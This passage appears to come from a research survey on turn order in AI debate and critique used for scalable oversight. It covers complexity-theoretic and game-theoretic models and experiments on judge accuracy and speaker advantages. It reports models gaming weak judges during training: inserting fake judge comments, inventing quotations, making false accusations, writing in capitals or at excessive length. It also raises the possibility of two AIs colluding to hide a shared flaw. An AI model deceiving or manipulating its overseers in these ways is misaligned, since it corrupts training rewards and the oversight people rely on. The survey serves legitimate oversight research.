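In *Search versus Decision for S2P*, Fortnow (2025) pictures this as a table with a row for each message from the "yes" speaker and a column for each message from the "no" speaker. Each cell holds the judge's verdict. If the correct answer is "yes", at least one row must contain only "yes", and if it is "no", at least one column must contain only "no". The following table has no such row or column.

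| | "No" speaker writes C | "No" speaker writes D |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" speaker writes A | Yes | No |
| "Yes" speaker writes B | No | Yes |

In this table, whoever replies can always win, but two speakers who can't see each other's statements can only guess. A judge for a problem in Σ₂P can use tables like this one because the "no" speaker always replies, whereas a judge for a problem in S₂P can't because neither speaker sees the other's statement before writing.

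S₂P lies inside both Σ₂P and Π₂P, since a message that beats every possible opposing message still wins when the opponent reads it first. S₂P therefore contains exactly the problems for which some one-round judge gives the right answer regardless of who speaks first, provided both speakers play perfectly. This requirement probably excludes some problems that a judge could decide with a fixed speaking order. Fortnow thinks it unlikely that S₂P contains even all the problems in both Σ₂P and Π₂P.

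Speakers can still help a judge a lot without seeing each other's messages. Russell and Sundaram show that S₂P contains every problem that a polynomial-time program could solve if it could get instant answers to questions in NP. In their proof, both speakers write out the whole computation, and the judge looks for the first step where the two records differ. In the protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, the opponent points to the error instead. This makes little difference when the judge is a program, but it would probably help a person comparing two long records.

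Simultaneous turns can settle the same problems as alternating turns if there are enough rounds. Suppose both speakers write in every round and can read all the earlier rounds. The judge announces that only Alice's messages will count in odd rounds and only Bob's in even rounds. Bob's first message that counts comes in round two, after he has read Alice's first, and Alice can answer it in round three. This recreates an alternating debate but takes about twice as many rounds. With polynomially many rounds, simultaneous turns can therefore settle every problem in PSPACE too. Russell and Sundaram prove a version of this for fixed lengths. They show that k simultaneous rounds can settle every problem that k alternating messages can, and only problems that 2k alternating messages can.

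This imitation works only if the judge ignores off-turn messages. A human judge may not be able to ignore a message after reading it, so the designer would do better to remove off-turn messages from the transcript. The imitation also gives one speaker the last word again, since nobody can answer the message that counts in the final round. If the judge instead counts both messages in every round, the speakers are on equal terms, but Irving and colleagues warn that such a game may be noisier or harder to learn.

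Hiding each speaker's messages from the other can also increase what a judge can settle. *Parallel approximation of min-max problems* (2010) reviews games in which the judge exchanges messages privately with each speaker. With one turn, these games correspond roughly to a version of S₂P that uses randomness. With two turns they reach PSPACE, and with many turns they reach EXP, the problems solvable in exponential time. An examiner who questions two witnesses separately has a similar advantage, because neither witness can adapt their story to what the other was asked.

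### Limited time and a rule for weighing arguments

These complexity classes describe what a suitable judge could achieve, not how often a judge with too little time goes wrong. *Debates and Decisions* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2001) counts such errors in a model small enough to check by hand. A listener must choose between two outcomes. Five aspects of the question each favour one outcome, and the right choice is the one that most of them favour. Two debaters know all five aspects, but each wants their own side to win regardless. They can reveal only aspects that truly favour their side, and there is time for only two arguments in total. The listener decides in advance which combinations of arguments will win.

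One of Glazer and Rubinstein's examples has two television channels and five expert reports on which channel is better, one for each weekday. There are 2⁵ = 32 possible sets of reports. For each procedure, Glazer and Rubinstein find the rule that gives the wrong verdict in the fewest sets, counting a coin toss as half an error.

| Procedure | Fewest errors out of 32 |
|---|---|
| One debater makes both arguments | 4 |
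| Each makes one argument without seeing the other's | 5 |
| One makes an argument and the other replies | 3 |

With a single speaker, the best rule lets the advocate of channel A win by citing any two of Monday, Tuesday and Wednesday, or both Thursday and Friday. The advocate can always do so if there are three days when channel A is better. The four errors occur when channel A is better on only two days and those days form one of the winning pairs.

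Allowing a reply can reduce the errors to three. One rule that achieves this is as follows.

| A's advocate cites | B's advocate wins only by citing |
|---|---|
| Monday | Tuesday |
| Tuesday | Wednesday or Friday |
| Wednesday | Thursday |
| Thursday | Tuesday or Friday |
| Friday | Monday or Thursday |

Suppose channel A is better only on Tuesday and Wednesday, so B should win. B's advocate can win by answering Tuesday with Friday, or Wednesday with Thursday. Now suppose A is also better on Friday, so A should win. A's advocate cites Tuesday, and B's advocate has neither of the replies that would win. If the advocates had to write under this rule without seeing each other's arguments, B's advocate in the first case would have to choose between Thursday and Friday without knowing which day A's advocate had cited.

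But a reply doesn't help under every rule. Under the best simultaneous rule that Glazer and Rubinstein give, B's advocate wins only by citing a day next to the one A's advocate cites, with Friday counted as next to Monday. In ten of the 32 sets, each advocate wins half the time when both play their best, so the listener makes five errors on average. If B's advocate could reply under the same rule, B would win all ten, five of them wrongly. The listener would still make five errors, so the rule has to change for the reply to help.

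The three-error rule also gives different weight to equally informative reports. A wins if A's advocate cites Monday and B's replies with Wednesday, and also if A's cites Wednesday and B's replies with Monday. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that every optimal rule in their model has a pair of reports like this. The choice of reply is itself evidence, so the difference is not a bias towards the opening argument. If B's advocate answers Monday with Wednesday instead of Tuesday, the listener can infer that Tuesday's report favours A. In the equilibrium they describe, after A's advocate cites Monday, the probability that A is the better channel is 0.2 if the reply is Tuesday, 0.75 if it is Wednesday and 1 if it is Thursday or Friday.

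People seem to have a similar intuition. Glazer and Rubinstein asked 58 people whether to answer a report about Tuesday with one about Wednesday or one about Thursday, and about 69 per cent chose Wednesday. But this doesn't show that people could follow a rule as intricate as the one in the table. They also considered rules that use only two natural categories, such as cities inside and outside the Far East. The best sequential rule of this kind makes seven errors, compared with only four when a single speaker is heard under the same categories.

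A different kind of reply removes the errors. A's advocate claims, without proof, that channel A is better on three named days, and B's advocate wins by showing that the claim is false for one of them. The listener checks at most one report. As in the prime-counting debate, one speaker makes a claim with many parts and the other chooses which part to test.

### Speakers who can reveal everything

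*Sequential persuasion* (Li and Norman, 2021) removes the limit on how much a speaker can say. Each speaker cares about which action the judge takes and designs an experiment that can reveal anything from nothing to the whole truth. Speakers don't know the result beforehand and cannot falsify it. When they take turns, they see the earlier designs before choosing their own. The judge then sees every design and result, updates by Bayes' rule and acts.

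In this setting, the prospect of a reply can make a speaker reveal less. In one of Li and Norman's examples, the world has two possible states, and the judge is initially 80 per cent sure of one of them. A sender acting alone designs an experiment that leaves the judge either 50 or 100 per cent sure of that state, and the judge reaches certainty 60 per cent of the time. If a second sender moves last and would reveal more to a judge who was only 50 per cent sure, the first sender prevents this by designing an experiment that leaves the judge either 67 or 100 per cent sure. The second sender then adds nothing, and the judge reaches certainty only 40 per cent of the time. If the second sender moves first, the judge learns the true state.

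When senders present simultaneously, a sender who wants to reveal more doesn't have to worry about how a later sender will respond, so in equilibrium no sender wants to add any information. Li and Norman prove that, except in special cases where a sender is exactly indifferent, no simultaneous equilibrium is less informative than the sequential one. With only two possible states, the simultaneous equilibrium is at least as informative as the sequential one. With more states, the judge might learn something from each arrangement that they would not learn from the other.

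The result holds only if senders don't choose their experiments at random and each sender can design an experiment whose results are correlated with the others' in whatever way it chooses. Li and Norman show that without these conditions, sequential turns can be more informative. Hu and Sobel (2018), in *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, find that simultaneous turns permit full disclosure while sequential turns generally don't. But they caution that full disclosure may not be a convincing prediction, because it can go against the speakers' own interests.

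Li and Norman also find that extra rebuttals add little in their model. A sender who can reveal everything in a final turn does not need an earlier one, although a chance to open the exchange can still matter. To explain why courts allow several rounds of rebuttal, they suggest factors their model leaves out, such as limits on how complex one argument can be.

The danger that speakers will hold back is smaller when their interests are directly opposed, as in most proposals for AI debate. *Sequential Bayesian Persuasion* (Wu, 2021) shows that if two speakers' payoffs always add up to the same total, telling the whole truth is always an equilibrium, even when they take turns. If revealing everything would hurt one speaker, it would help the other by the same amount, so one of them has a reason to do it. Li and Norman's warning therefore applies mainly to speakers who share some interests, such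 as two AI systems that would both benefit from hiding the same flaw.

### Why the models disagree

The models reach different conclusions partly because they limit different things.

| Model | Limit on what speakers can say | Speakers' interests | Better arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity theory | Messages of polynomial length | Opposed | Sequential in one round; no difference in power over many rounds |
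| Glazer and Rubinstein | Two true arguments in total | Opposed | Sequential, under a carefully chosen rule |
| Li and Norman | None | Any | Simultaneous, or no worse, under the stated conditions |

A reply is valuable when the judge can examine only a small part of the case, because the opponent can point the judge to the part that matters. A reply adds less when each side can present everything to the judge at once, and the prospect of one may even discourage the first speaker. AI oversight usually resembles the first situation, which favours sequential turns, or several simultaneous rounds, over a single blind exchange.

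However, all these models assume that the order of the arguments affects the judge only in ways that help the judge find the truth. In complexity theory, the designer chooses the judge's program to suit the problem. Glazer and Rubinstein's listener responds to order only as the best rule requires, and Li and Norman's judge follows Bayes' rule. Real judges have their own habits, and speakers trained to win will learn to exploit them.

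In the Rome dispute, the latitudes favoured Rome by six to one and the snow favoured New York by two to one, so the Bayesian judge ended at 75 per cent for Rome. A judge with a strong recency effect might instead take the square root of the first argument's odds and square the second's. This judge would end at 96 per cent for Rome if the latitudes came last, but at 38 per cent if the snow did. The New York speaker could then win just by speaking second, without finding any flaw in the case for Rome. Irving and colleagues recognise this danger, and write that debate is not working if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

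How a speaker divides the evidence can also affect a judge who is merely too cautious. In *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, Azrieli and Das (2025) study a receiver who moves only part of the way from the old belief to the one that Bayes' rule requires. They find that a sender can often gain by giving such a receiver information in stages, which never helps with a Bayesian receiver. For example, a judge who always moves halfway goes from 50 to 72 per cent after evidence with a force of 16 to 1, but goes to 65 and then to 77 per cent if a speaker divides the same evidence into two pieces of 4 to 1.

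The last speaker can also mislead the judge more easily in a real debate than in these models. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters can present only true evidence, and Li and Norman's senders cannot falsify their results. The debates in complexity theory allow lies, but they end with something the judge can check alone, such as whether one number is prime. By contrast, the judge has no map to check the New York speaker's false claim that the city reaches past 42 degrees, and the Rome speaker has no turn left to rebut it.

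## Experiments on turn order in debate and critique

In the theoretical models, the judge either uses the order of the arguments well or ignores it. Experimenters working with real judges have measured how often the judge reaches the right verdict and how often each speaker wins. Speaking second can change a debater's chance of winning without changing the judge's overall accuracy, which explains much of the apparent conflict between the results.

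### Judge accuracy under both turn styles

Kenton and colleagues (2024) ran the broadest direct comparison, though with models that are now far behind the best. Their debates covered nine tasks with 128 questions each. In three tasks, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not see. Five others covered subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, and one combined text with images. Gemini 1.5 Pro played both debaters, and the judges ranged from the much weaker Gemma 7B to Gemini 1.5 Pro itself. Judge accuracy did not differ significantly between simultaneous and sequential turns. Kenton and colleagues took this as a sign that the second speaker's unanswered rebuttal is unimportant.

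The result does not quite support that conclusion, partly because 128 questions are too few to detect small differences reliably. If a judge is right about 70 per cent of the time, two independent sets of 128 verdicts will differ by six points or more nearly a third of the time by chance. Pooling the tasks helps, so a large effect on accuracy would probably have shown up, but an effect of two or three points might not have.

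Kenton and colleagues randomly assigned the correct answer to the first or second speaker. This is a sensible precaution when measuring accuracy, but it also hides any advantage that both sides share equally, such as a bonus for speaking second, which would help the truthful side in half of the debates and hurt it in the other half.

Suppose a judge is right 80 per cent of the time when the truthful side speaks second, and 60 per cent of the time when it speaks first. If both orders are equally common, the judge's overall accuracy is 70 per cent. If the judge is also right 70 per cent of the time with simultaneous turns, comparing accuracy would show no difference between the formats, even though the second speaker wins 60 per cent of the sequential debates (80 per cent when it is truthful and 40 per cent when it is not).

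The difference matters when the verdict serves as the training reward. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns 0, the debaters in this example have the following expected rewards.

| | Speaks first | Speaks second |
|---|---|---|
| Truthful debater | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Untruthful debater | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Telling the truth adds 0.4 to a debater's reward in either speaking position, and speaking second adds 0.2 whether or not the debater is truthful. A truthful debater who speaks first therefore earns only 0.2 more than a liar who speaks second. If the judge were 90 per cent accurate when the truthful side spoke second and 50 per cent accurate when it spoke first, average accuracy would still be 70 per cent, but those two debaters would earn the same reward.

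A trainer can cancel a fixed bonus by comparing only speeches from the same speaking position. This is not enough if debaters can increase the bonus, for instance by saving a false claim for a turn that nobody can answer. Averaging also fails if the truthful side speaks first in most debates. In the example with 80 and 60 per cent accuracy, overall accuracy falls to 64 per cent if the truthful side opens four debates out of five.

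### Wins for the second speaker

In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) counted wins by speaking order. The debates concerned 145 moral dilemmas and contested opinions, such as whether a student should look up answers during an online exam. Four models debated in every pairing, with three turns for each speaker, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged all the debates. Each of the six pairs held 290 sequential debates, and each model opened half of them. If speaking order made no difference, the second speaker would win about 145 of a pair's 290 debates, and rarely fewer than 128 or more than 162. In five of the six pairs, the second speaker won significantly more than half.

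The exception was the pairing of OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, in which o3 won 76 per cent of the debates. When two models differ greatly in skill, speaking order can have less effect on who wins. If one model won every debate, the second speaker would win exactly half.

This result is compatible with the one from 2024, and both would hold for a judge like the one in the example. Carro and colleagues could not measure accuracy because their questions had no agreed answers. Kenton and colleagues did compare accuracy, but their comparison could not reveal a bonus that their random assignment averaged out.

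However, how the debaters got their sides may have inflated the second speaker's total. The opening speaker chose a side after reading a description of a judge whose views conflicted with the opener's own earlier opinion, and the second speaker took the other side. Models often switched sides to suit the described judge, but the real judge had no such views and was only instructed to be objective.

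For example, suppose two models both think that looking up answers in an exam is wrong, and they debate the question twice, with each opening once. Both read that the judge doesn't mind cheating, so whichever model opens defends it, and the second speaker argues against it. If Claude 3.5 Haiku also thinks that cheating is wrong, the second speaker may win both debates for reasons unrelated to turn order.

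This could well have happened often, because the judge had strong leanings. In the sequential debates, its verdicts on a given question favoured the same side about 86 per cent of the time on average, whichever models were debating. Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial part. A cleaner test would assign the sides and hold four debates for each question and pair of models, so that each model argues each side both first and second.

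Carro and colleagues could run a swap test on debates with simultaneous turns by showing the judge every debate in both orders. They could not do this with sequential turns, because a rebuttal makes no sense if the judge reads it before the argument it answers. Instead, they had to switch which debater spoke first and hold a new debate.

The second speaker in a sequential debate may win because the judge favours whatever it reads last, or because the speaker made good use of the chance to reply. A designer can estimate the first effect by showing the same judge simultaneous debates with the speeches in both orders. If the text read last gains 5 points there, and the second speaker gains 15 points in sequential debates, then perhaps 10 points come from the reply. Those 10 points are a problem if the replies won by making false claims that the other speaker had no chance to answer, rather than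 by exposing real errors. The test needs questions with known answers to distinguish these cases.

Other judges, including people, may respond differently to speaking order. The detective-story debates of Liu and colleagues cannot show whether human judges do, because the same side always spoke first within each story. In their 2026 study of human and model judges, Carro and colleagues used simultaneous turns to avoid the issue, citing the earlier second-speaker result. The precaution is reasonable, but that result comes from one model judge and from debates in which order and side were confounded.

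### Group discussions without a judge

Researchers also use "debate" for discussions in which several models work on a question together and then vote. In these discussions, speaking first appears to be the advantage. In *When Order Matters*, Xu, Hooi and Qiao (2026) grouped one stronger model with two copies of a weaker one. The three spoke in a fixed order for four rounds, each reading everything said so far, and the majority answer in the last round became the group's answer. Xu and colleagues tested ten combinations of models on 798 multiple-choice questions, with the stronger model speaking either first or last.

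The stronger model's influence is the share of questions on which the group chose that model's answer, counting only questions where the two kinds of model gave different answers when working alone and the group later settled on one of those answers.

| | Stronger model speaks last | Stronger model speaks first |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger model's influence | 58.8% | 79.8% |
| Accuracy of the group | 66.4% | 68.8% |

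Turn order affected whose answer won much more than it affected accuracy. Putting the stronger model first raised its influence by 21 percentage points but the group's accuracy by only 2.3 points. In either order, the groups were more accurate than the stronger model alone, which scored 62.3 per cent.

The models in these groups both speak and vote, and they may change their minds. In a debate before a judge, the speakers have fixed sides, so the first speaker can't win by persuading the opponent. Conformity probably explains part of the first-speaker advantage in the groups. When Xu and colleagues had the stronger model speak last and told it to be less agreeable, its influence rose by 9.6 points and the group's accuracy by 1.6. Telling it to be more agreeable lowered its influence by 11.1 points and the group's accuracy by 5.1.

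However, their comparison does not isolate the effect of being first. A stronger model that speaks last has already read two answers from copies of the same weaker model, and those answers may well agree. Moving the stronger model to the middle would help separate the influence of a majority from that of an earlier speaker.

Xu and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Zhang and colleagues that found the opposite order effect. Zhang's group changed only the order in which an agent read viewpoints that models had written independently, and later viewpoints had more influence. So a model may be influenced most by the text nearest the end of its input while the group still moves towards the first speaker's view, because the first speech shapes the later ones. Neither result shows whether an outside judge will favour the first or the second speaker in a two-sided debate.

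### Critique as a reply

The first step of a critique has to be sequential, since a critic must see an answer to assess it. After that, the designer can choose only whether the proposer may respond, whether the critic may reply, and who speaks last.

In critique, the proposer always speaks first, so any advantage of speaking second always goes to the critic. Random assignment of sides avoids this. Suppose a critic attacks every proposal, and the judge decides correctly on 80 per cent of the wrong proposals but only 60 per cent of the right ones. If half the proposals are right, the judge is accurate 70 per cent of the time. If the proposer improves so that four out of five proposals are right, accuracy falls to 64 per cent, even though the judge has not changed.

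Elasky and colleagues tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger one's answers. They used 976 programming problems and 120 logic puzzles, with five pairings of a debater model and a judge model. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposed answer, so it did not have to attack a correct one. They compared this setup with consultancy, in which the proposer defended its answer alone.

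They scored the judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well a judge identifies correct and incorrect answers, so a judge cannot score well by approving everything. The table's last column gives the change in percentage points when a critic joined.

| Task | Debater (solves alone) | Judge (solves alone) | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B (73.7%) | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | +14.0 |
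| Code | gpt-oss-120B (67.7%) | gpt-oss-20B (59.0%) | +1.4, not significant |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B (65.2%) | Qwen3-4B (52.0%) | −0.2, not significant |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro (62.5%) | Gemini 3 Flash (12.5%) | +14.0 |
| Logic | Opus 4.6 (60.5%) | Opus 4.5 (28.8%) | +15.7 |

The gain for the first pairing depends partly on the judge's prompt. With a simpler prompt it was 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more reliable figure. In the three pairings that benefited, judges approved 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong answers and rejected right answers about as often as before. This is useful for training because approving a wrong answer rewards the model for faulty work.

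In the three pairings that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's points instead of just repeating them. Neither was true of the other two pairings. Elasky and colleagues reviewed the judges' explanations to see how often a correct verdict included the judge's own check of the answer. In the three successful pairings, the rate was 78 per cent or higher in every format. When gpt-oss-20B was the judge, the rate was between 67 and 82 per cent without a critic and between 16 and 31 per cent with one. The critic's presence seems to have led this judge to check less often. With only five pairings, and both conditions failing in the same two, it is plausible but not established that a pairing must meet both conditions to benefit.

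Elasky and colleagues then removed the rebuttals, so the judge saw only the answer and the critic's opening critique. This made no measurable difference, and on the three pairings that benefited, verdicts with and without rebuttals agreed 94 to 99 per cent of the time. Elasky and colleagues recommend the shorter procedure of one answer and one independent critique when the aim is only to label an answer as right or wrong.

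The critic's opening is already a reply to the proposer's answer, so the experiment does not show that replies are useless, only that further replies added nothing once the judge had read the first. There is also some evidence that the gain did not come simply from hearing a second speaker. On the code problems, Elasky and colleagues added a second consultant who worked independently of the first, and this did not close the gap with critique.

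### Extra rounds without training

In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues had people argue for different answers to hard questions about long passages, with other people as judges. Neither one-turn nor two-turn debates significantly improved the judges' accuracy, as Kenton and colleagues (2024) report. Julian Michael and colleagues later found that debates between skilled people did help judges, which they attributed partly to longer, more flexible and more interactive exchanges. Two turns may therefore have been too few for people to use replies well, but the studies also differed in other ways.

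Kenton and colleagues shortened their debates between models from three rounds to one and found no significant effect on accuracy. With simultaneous turns, debaters can reply to each other only after the first round, so having two more rounds for replies made no detectable difference.

Judges sometimes failed to make use of good replies. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 wrong verdicts by their strongest judge on a task that required following chains of logical statements. In 11 of them the judge had made a logical error, and the losing debater had often pointed out the flaw in the winner's argument. The judges in Elasky and colleagues' study who stopped checking failed in a similar way. A reply can direct a judge to the right step, as the theory requires, but the judge still has to check that step correctly.

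The choice of task also matters. Many debate experiments use reading questions about a passage that only the debaters can see, so a judge may gain most from the quotations they supply. According to Kenton and colleagues, a study by Akbir Khan and others found that judges were more accurate when they saw verified quotations alone than when they saw quotations with arguments. A reply can add little in tasks like this, unlike in a long calculation, where it can point out the one wrong line.

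### Rebuttals once debaters are trained

The strongest argument for keeping rebuttals is that the debaters in these experiments had not been trained to debate. A language model that was never rewarded for exposing an opponent's mistakes may use its extra turn to repeat itself. Kenton and colleagues raised this possibility when they found no benefit from extra rounds. The usual way to test it is to train debaters through self-play, in which copies of one model debate each other and the judge's verdicts provide the reward.

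In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories that the judge could not read. Each side gave two speeches, and the two sides spoke simultaneously in each round. During training, the model produced two speeches for the same side at the same point in a debate. The researchers played out the rest of the debate from each speech and adjusted the model towards the one that left the judge more confident in its side. Any fixed advantage of speaking from that position applied to both speeches, so it cancelled out in the comparison.

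The fully trained model won 67 per cent of its debates against other versions, up from 31 per cent before self-play. The judge's accuracy rose by 4 percentage points, even though the rewards were based on the judge's confidence, not on the correct answers. Models trained as consultants, without an opponent, also became more persuasive but did not make the judge more accurate.

To find out whether refutation was responsible, Arnesen and colleagues compared debate with three forms of consultancy.

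| What the judge receives | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant's case, for either answer | 68% |
| A case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| A case for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate, in which each side can answer the other | 77% |

Most of the improvement comes from the judge reading cases for both answers together. Letting the speakers answer each other adds at most two points, and some of that may be due to the consultants' different training. One-turn debates, which contain no replies, produced verdicts as accurate as those from two-turn debates. Arnesen and colleagues concluded that they had little evidence that refutation affected the judge's decisions.

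Training changed the debaters' use of evidence instead. The fully trained debater quoted 96 per cent more words from the story than it had before self-play, whereas the consultant quoted less and mostly repeated its earlier quotations in its second speech. So an opponent can improve a speaker's case during training even if the judge ignores their direct exchanges, and simultaneous turns are enough to get this benefit. But the test was unfavourable to replies because the model was small and the judge depended on quotations from a text it couldn't see.

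Rebuttals have a better chance of helping in mathematics, where a solution can fail at one particular step. Kenton and colleagues (2026) trained a model to act as both proposer and critic on competition-style problems, with a weaker model as judge. Without a critic, the proposer learned to win approval for wrong answers, using tricks such as inserting fake comments from the judge. When a critic trained alongside the proposer, the judge stayed reliable for much longer, and the proposer's best accuracy was 74.7 per cent, compared with 72.6 per cent without a critic. Training with an automatic answer checker reached 77.3 per cent. In preliminary runs, a critic that did not train with the proposer gave no such benefit, which suggests that practice in replying matters.

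Kenton and colleagues then let the proposer rebut the critique. In early experiments with their standard judge, this showed no advantage over a single critique, which is consistent with what Elasky and colleagues found for untrained debaters. They also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words, which made it unlikely to solve the problems by itself. With this judge, a critique helped, and adding a rebuttal helped further. The proposer's accuracy almost matched its accuracy with the standard judge and a single critique.

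This is the best evidence here that a rebuttal can matter in training, and it concerns the situation scalable oversight is meant for, in which the judge cannot do the task alone. The exchanges were less encouraging. When the critic spoke last before the weakened judge, it learned to bluff by inventing quotations, falsely accusing the proposer of misreading the problem, and writing in capitals, and the judge was easily swayed. Once the proposer could answer, the judge paid more attention to the mathematical details, but the proposer also resorted to capitals and accusations.

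A critic who speaks last also needs a word limit. In early experiments without one, the critic learned to write at great length and won on almost all problems because the judge favoured longer text. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they leave less room to explain a subtle error.

Other recent training results are mixed. Kenton and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Gould and colleagues, who imitated training by picking the best of several attempts at each speech. Critique improved accuracy, but optimising the critic this way added little. In a similar mathematics experiment by Wells and colleagues, the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Kenton and colleagues also rewarded a critic for bringing the judge to the correct verdict, whether or not the proposer was right. The critic improved only slowly, although the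 same model quickly learned to identify correct solutions when trained only to do that, so the main difficulty was apparently persuading this judge.

The rebuttal in these experiments answered the critique and also made the proposer, rather than the critic, the last to speak. The weakened judge may have improved because the rebuttal exposed the critic's bluffs, or because the bluffs were no longer the last thing it read. A fourth turn, with the critic speaking last again, would help to distinguish these explanations. If the judge became as easy to mislead as it was without the rebuttal, the benefit probably came from who spoke last, but if it stayed reliable, the content of the rebuttal would be the better explanation.

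## Giving the judge both claims at once or one as a follow-up

In most of these debates, the judge read the arguments before answering. But a judge may already have answered when a rival claim arrives, as when a user disagrees with a chatbot. Kim and Khashabi started from the apparent contradiction that language models often give in when a user challenges them, yet developers trust the same models to pick the better of two answers.

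### One counterargument in two arrangements

Kim and Khashabi took 300 multiple-choice questions from each of five public datasets, which cover everyday common sense, logic, medicine, and academic subjects at two levels of difficulty. Eight models answered them with brief reasoning. The models were DeepSeek V3, three sizes of GPT-4.1, GPT-4o mini, and three of Meta's Llama models, all now well behind the best models.

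For each model, the researchers paired its answers with different answers that other models had given to the same questions. When the tested model was wrong, they took the other answer from a model that was right, so every pair contained exactly one correct answer. The tested model had given the correct answer in about half of the pairs, though the share was lower for GPT-4.1 nano (40 per cent) and GPT-4o mini (46 per cent). They tested each model on between 328 and 594 pairs.

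In the follow-up version, a user message gave the rival's full reasoning and asked the model for a final choice. In the side-by-side version, a single prompt contained both answers, labelled only as the first and second response.

The persuasion rate is the percentage of pairs in which the model ended up with the rival answer. Kim and Khashabi also calculate it separately for pairs in which the model's first answer was correct, where adopting the rival answer is a mistake, and for pairs in which it was wrong, where doing so is a correction.

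| Average over eight models | Follow-up | Side by side |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the rival answer, all pairs | 56.1% | 43.6% |
| Adopted it when the first answer was correct | 45.2% | 31.1% |
| Adopted it when the first answer was wrong | 66.4% | 55.7% |

Seven of the eight models adopted the rival answer more often when it came as a follow-up than when both answers were presented side by side, although for DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 mini the overall difference could be due to chance. GPT-4o mini did the opposite, adopting the rival answer in 37.6 per cent of follow-ups and 46.1 per cent of side-by-side comparisons, a statistically significant difference.

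### From persuasion to accuracy

A model that gives way more often makes more mistakes and more corrections, so the persuasion rate alone does not show which arrangement is better. Accuracy after the challenge is

final accuracy = p × (1 − persuasion when right) + (1 − p) × persuasion when wrong

where p is the share of first answers that were correct. If p is one half, this simplifies to 50 per cent plus half the difference between the two persuasion rates. Kim and Khashabi call that difference the correction rate. It averaged 24.6 points side by side and 21.1 points as a follow-up, which gives a final accuracy of about 62.3 and 60.6 per cent. (The formula ignores switches to a third answer, which made up only about 1 to 3 per cent of cases.) A gap of 12.5 points in persuasion thus becomes a gap of 1.7 points in accuracy.

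The next table applies the same conversion to each model, treating half of its first answers as correct.

| Model | Persuasion, follow-up | Persuasion, side by side | Accuracy, follow-up | Accuracy, side by side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 36.5% | 31.7% | 59.1% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.2% | 26.5% | 62.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 34.4% | 28.0% | 63.7% | 61.7% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 74.6% | 66.1% | 56.9% | 58.8% |
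| GPT-4o mini | 37.6% | 46.1% | 59.9% | 59.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 86.0% | 56.5% | 55.7% | 63.2% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 65.1% | 40.6% | 65.5% | 65.0% |
| Llama-4-Scout | 77.9% | 53.4% | 61.2% | 67.9% |

GPT-4.1 and Llama-3.3-70B are equally accurate as judges when they see both claims side by side. If one claim comes as a follow-up instead, GPT-4.1's accuracy barely falls, while Llama-3.3-70B's falls by 7.5 points because it accepts nearly every rebuttal, right or wrong. The average benefit of side-by-side presentation comes almost entirely from Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-4-Scout. Across the other six models, the average difference is close to zero, and three of them were slightly more accurate with the follow-up. A judge that is persuaded more often isn't necessarily less accurate. The follow-up raised Llama-4-Maverick's persuasion rate by 24.5 points but left its accuracy about the same.

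The benefit also depends on how often the judge starts out right. Suppose the average persuasion rates stayed the same while p changed.

| First answers correct | Final accuracy, follow-up | Final accuracy, side by side |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 64.1% | 58.3% |
| 50% | 60.6% | 62.3% |
| 80% | 57.1% | 66.3% |

The two arrangements are equally accurate when about 43 per cent of the first answers are correct. Below that, a judge that gives way to the critic more readily is more accurate. This is an argument for follow-ups in scalable oversight, where the judge may often be wrong when a strong critic disagrees with it. But a designer who knew that the critic was usually right could accept the critic's answer, which would be correct 80 per cent of the time in the first row. And if the designer uses the verdicts as a training reward, the critic has an incentive to exploit a judge that gives way easily.

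In the last row, the judge would do best by keeping all its first answers. Both arrangements make it do worse, but giving one claim as a follow-up does more than 1.5 times as much damage as giving both at once.

### What else changes with the arrangement

The two versions differ in their instructions, as well as in the turn structure, the speaker and who wrote the first answer. Kim and Khashabi told the model to reply to the follow-up with only a letter, whereas the side-by-side instructions asked it to analyse both lines of reasoning before answering. Only the side-by-side judge could therefore reason in writing after reading both claims. Kim and Khashabi also don't report a test with the order of the responses swapped, so a preference for the first or second response may have affected the side-by-side figures.

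Differences in instructions can matter a good deal. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026), GPT-4.1, one of the eight models, compared the same pairs of answers to 500 prompts under different instructions. Repeating the default instructions unchanged gave a different outcome (win, tie or loss) on 21.2 per cent of prompts. Instructions that asked for a verdict without reasoning and dropped several other requests raised that share by 28.2 percentage points. GPT-4.1's persuasion rates in the two arrangements differed by less than 10 points, so the instructions could plausibly account for some or all of the difference.

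The wording of the challenge had an even larger effect than the arrangement. Kim and Khashabi also tried user follow-ups that gave the rival answer without any reasoning. Models adopted that answer 24.1 per cent of the time after a formal request to assess it alongside their own earlier analysis, 53.8 per cent after "Are you sure? I think the answer is C", and 84.5 per cent after "The answer should be C". The last and most assertive wording persuaded models far more often than the full reasoning did, but by the same conversion it gives a final accuracy of only about 58.6 per cent.

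The models did respond to argument quality. In a sample of 319 full rebuttals, another model scored the reasoning on both sides on a 25-point scale. When the tested model changed its answer, the rebuttal's reasoning scored an average of 0.9 points higher than the original reasoning. When it kept its answer, the original reasoning scored an average of 2.6 points higher. So assertive wording probably adds to the effect of good reasons rather than replacing it.

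### Turns, speakers and the judge's own answer

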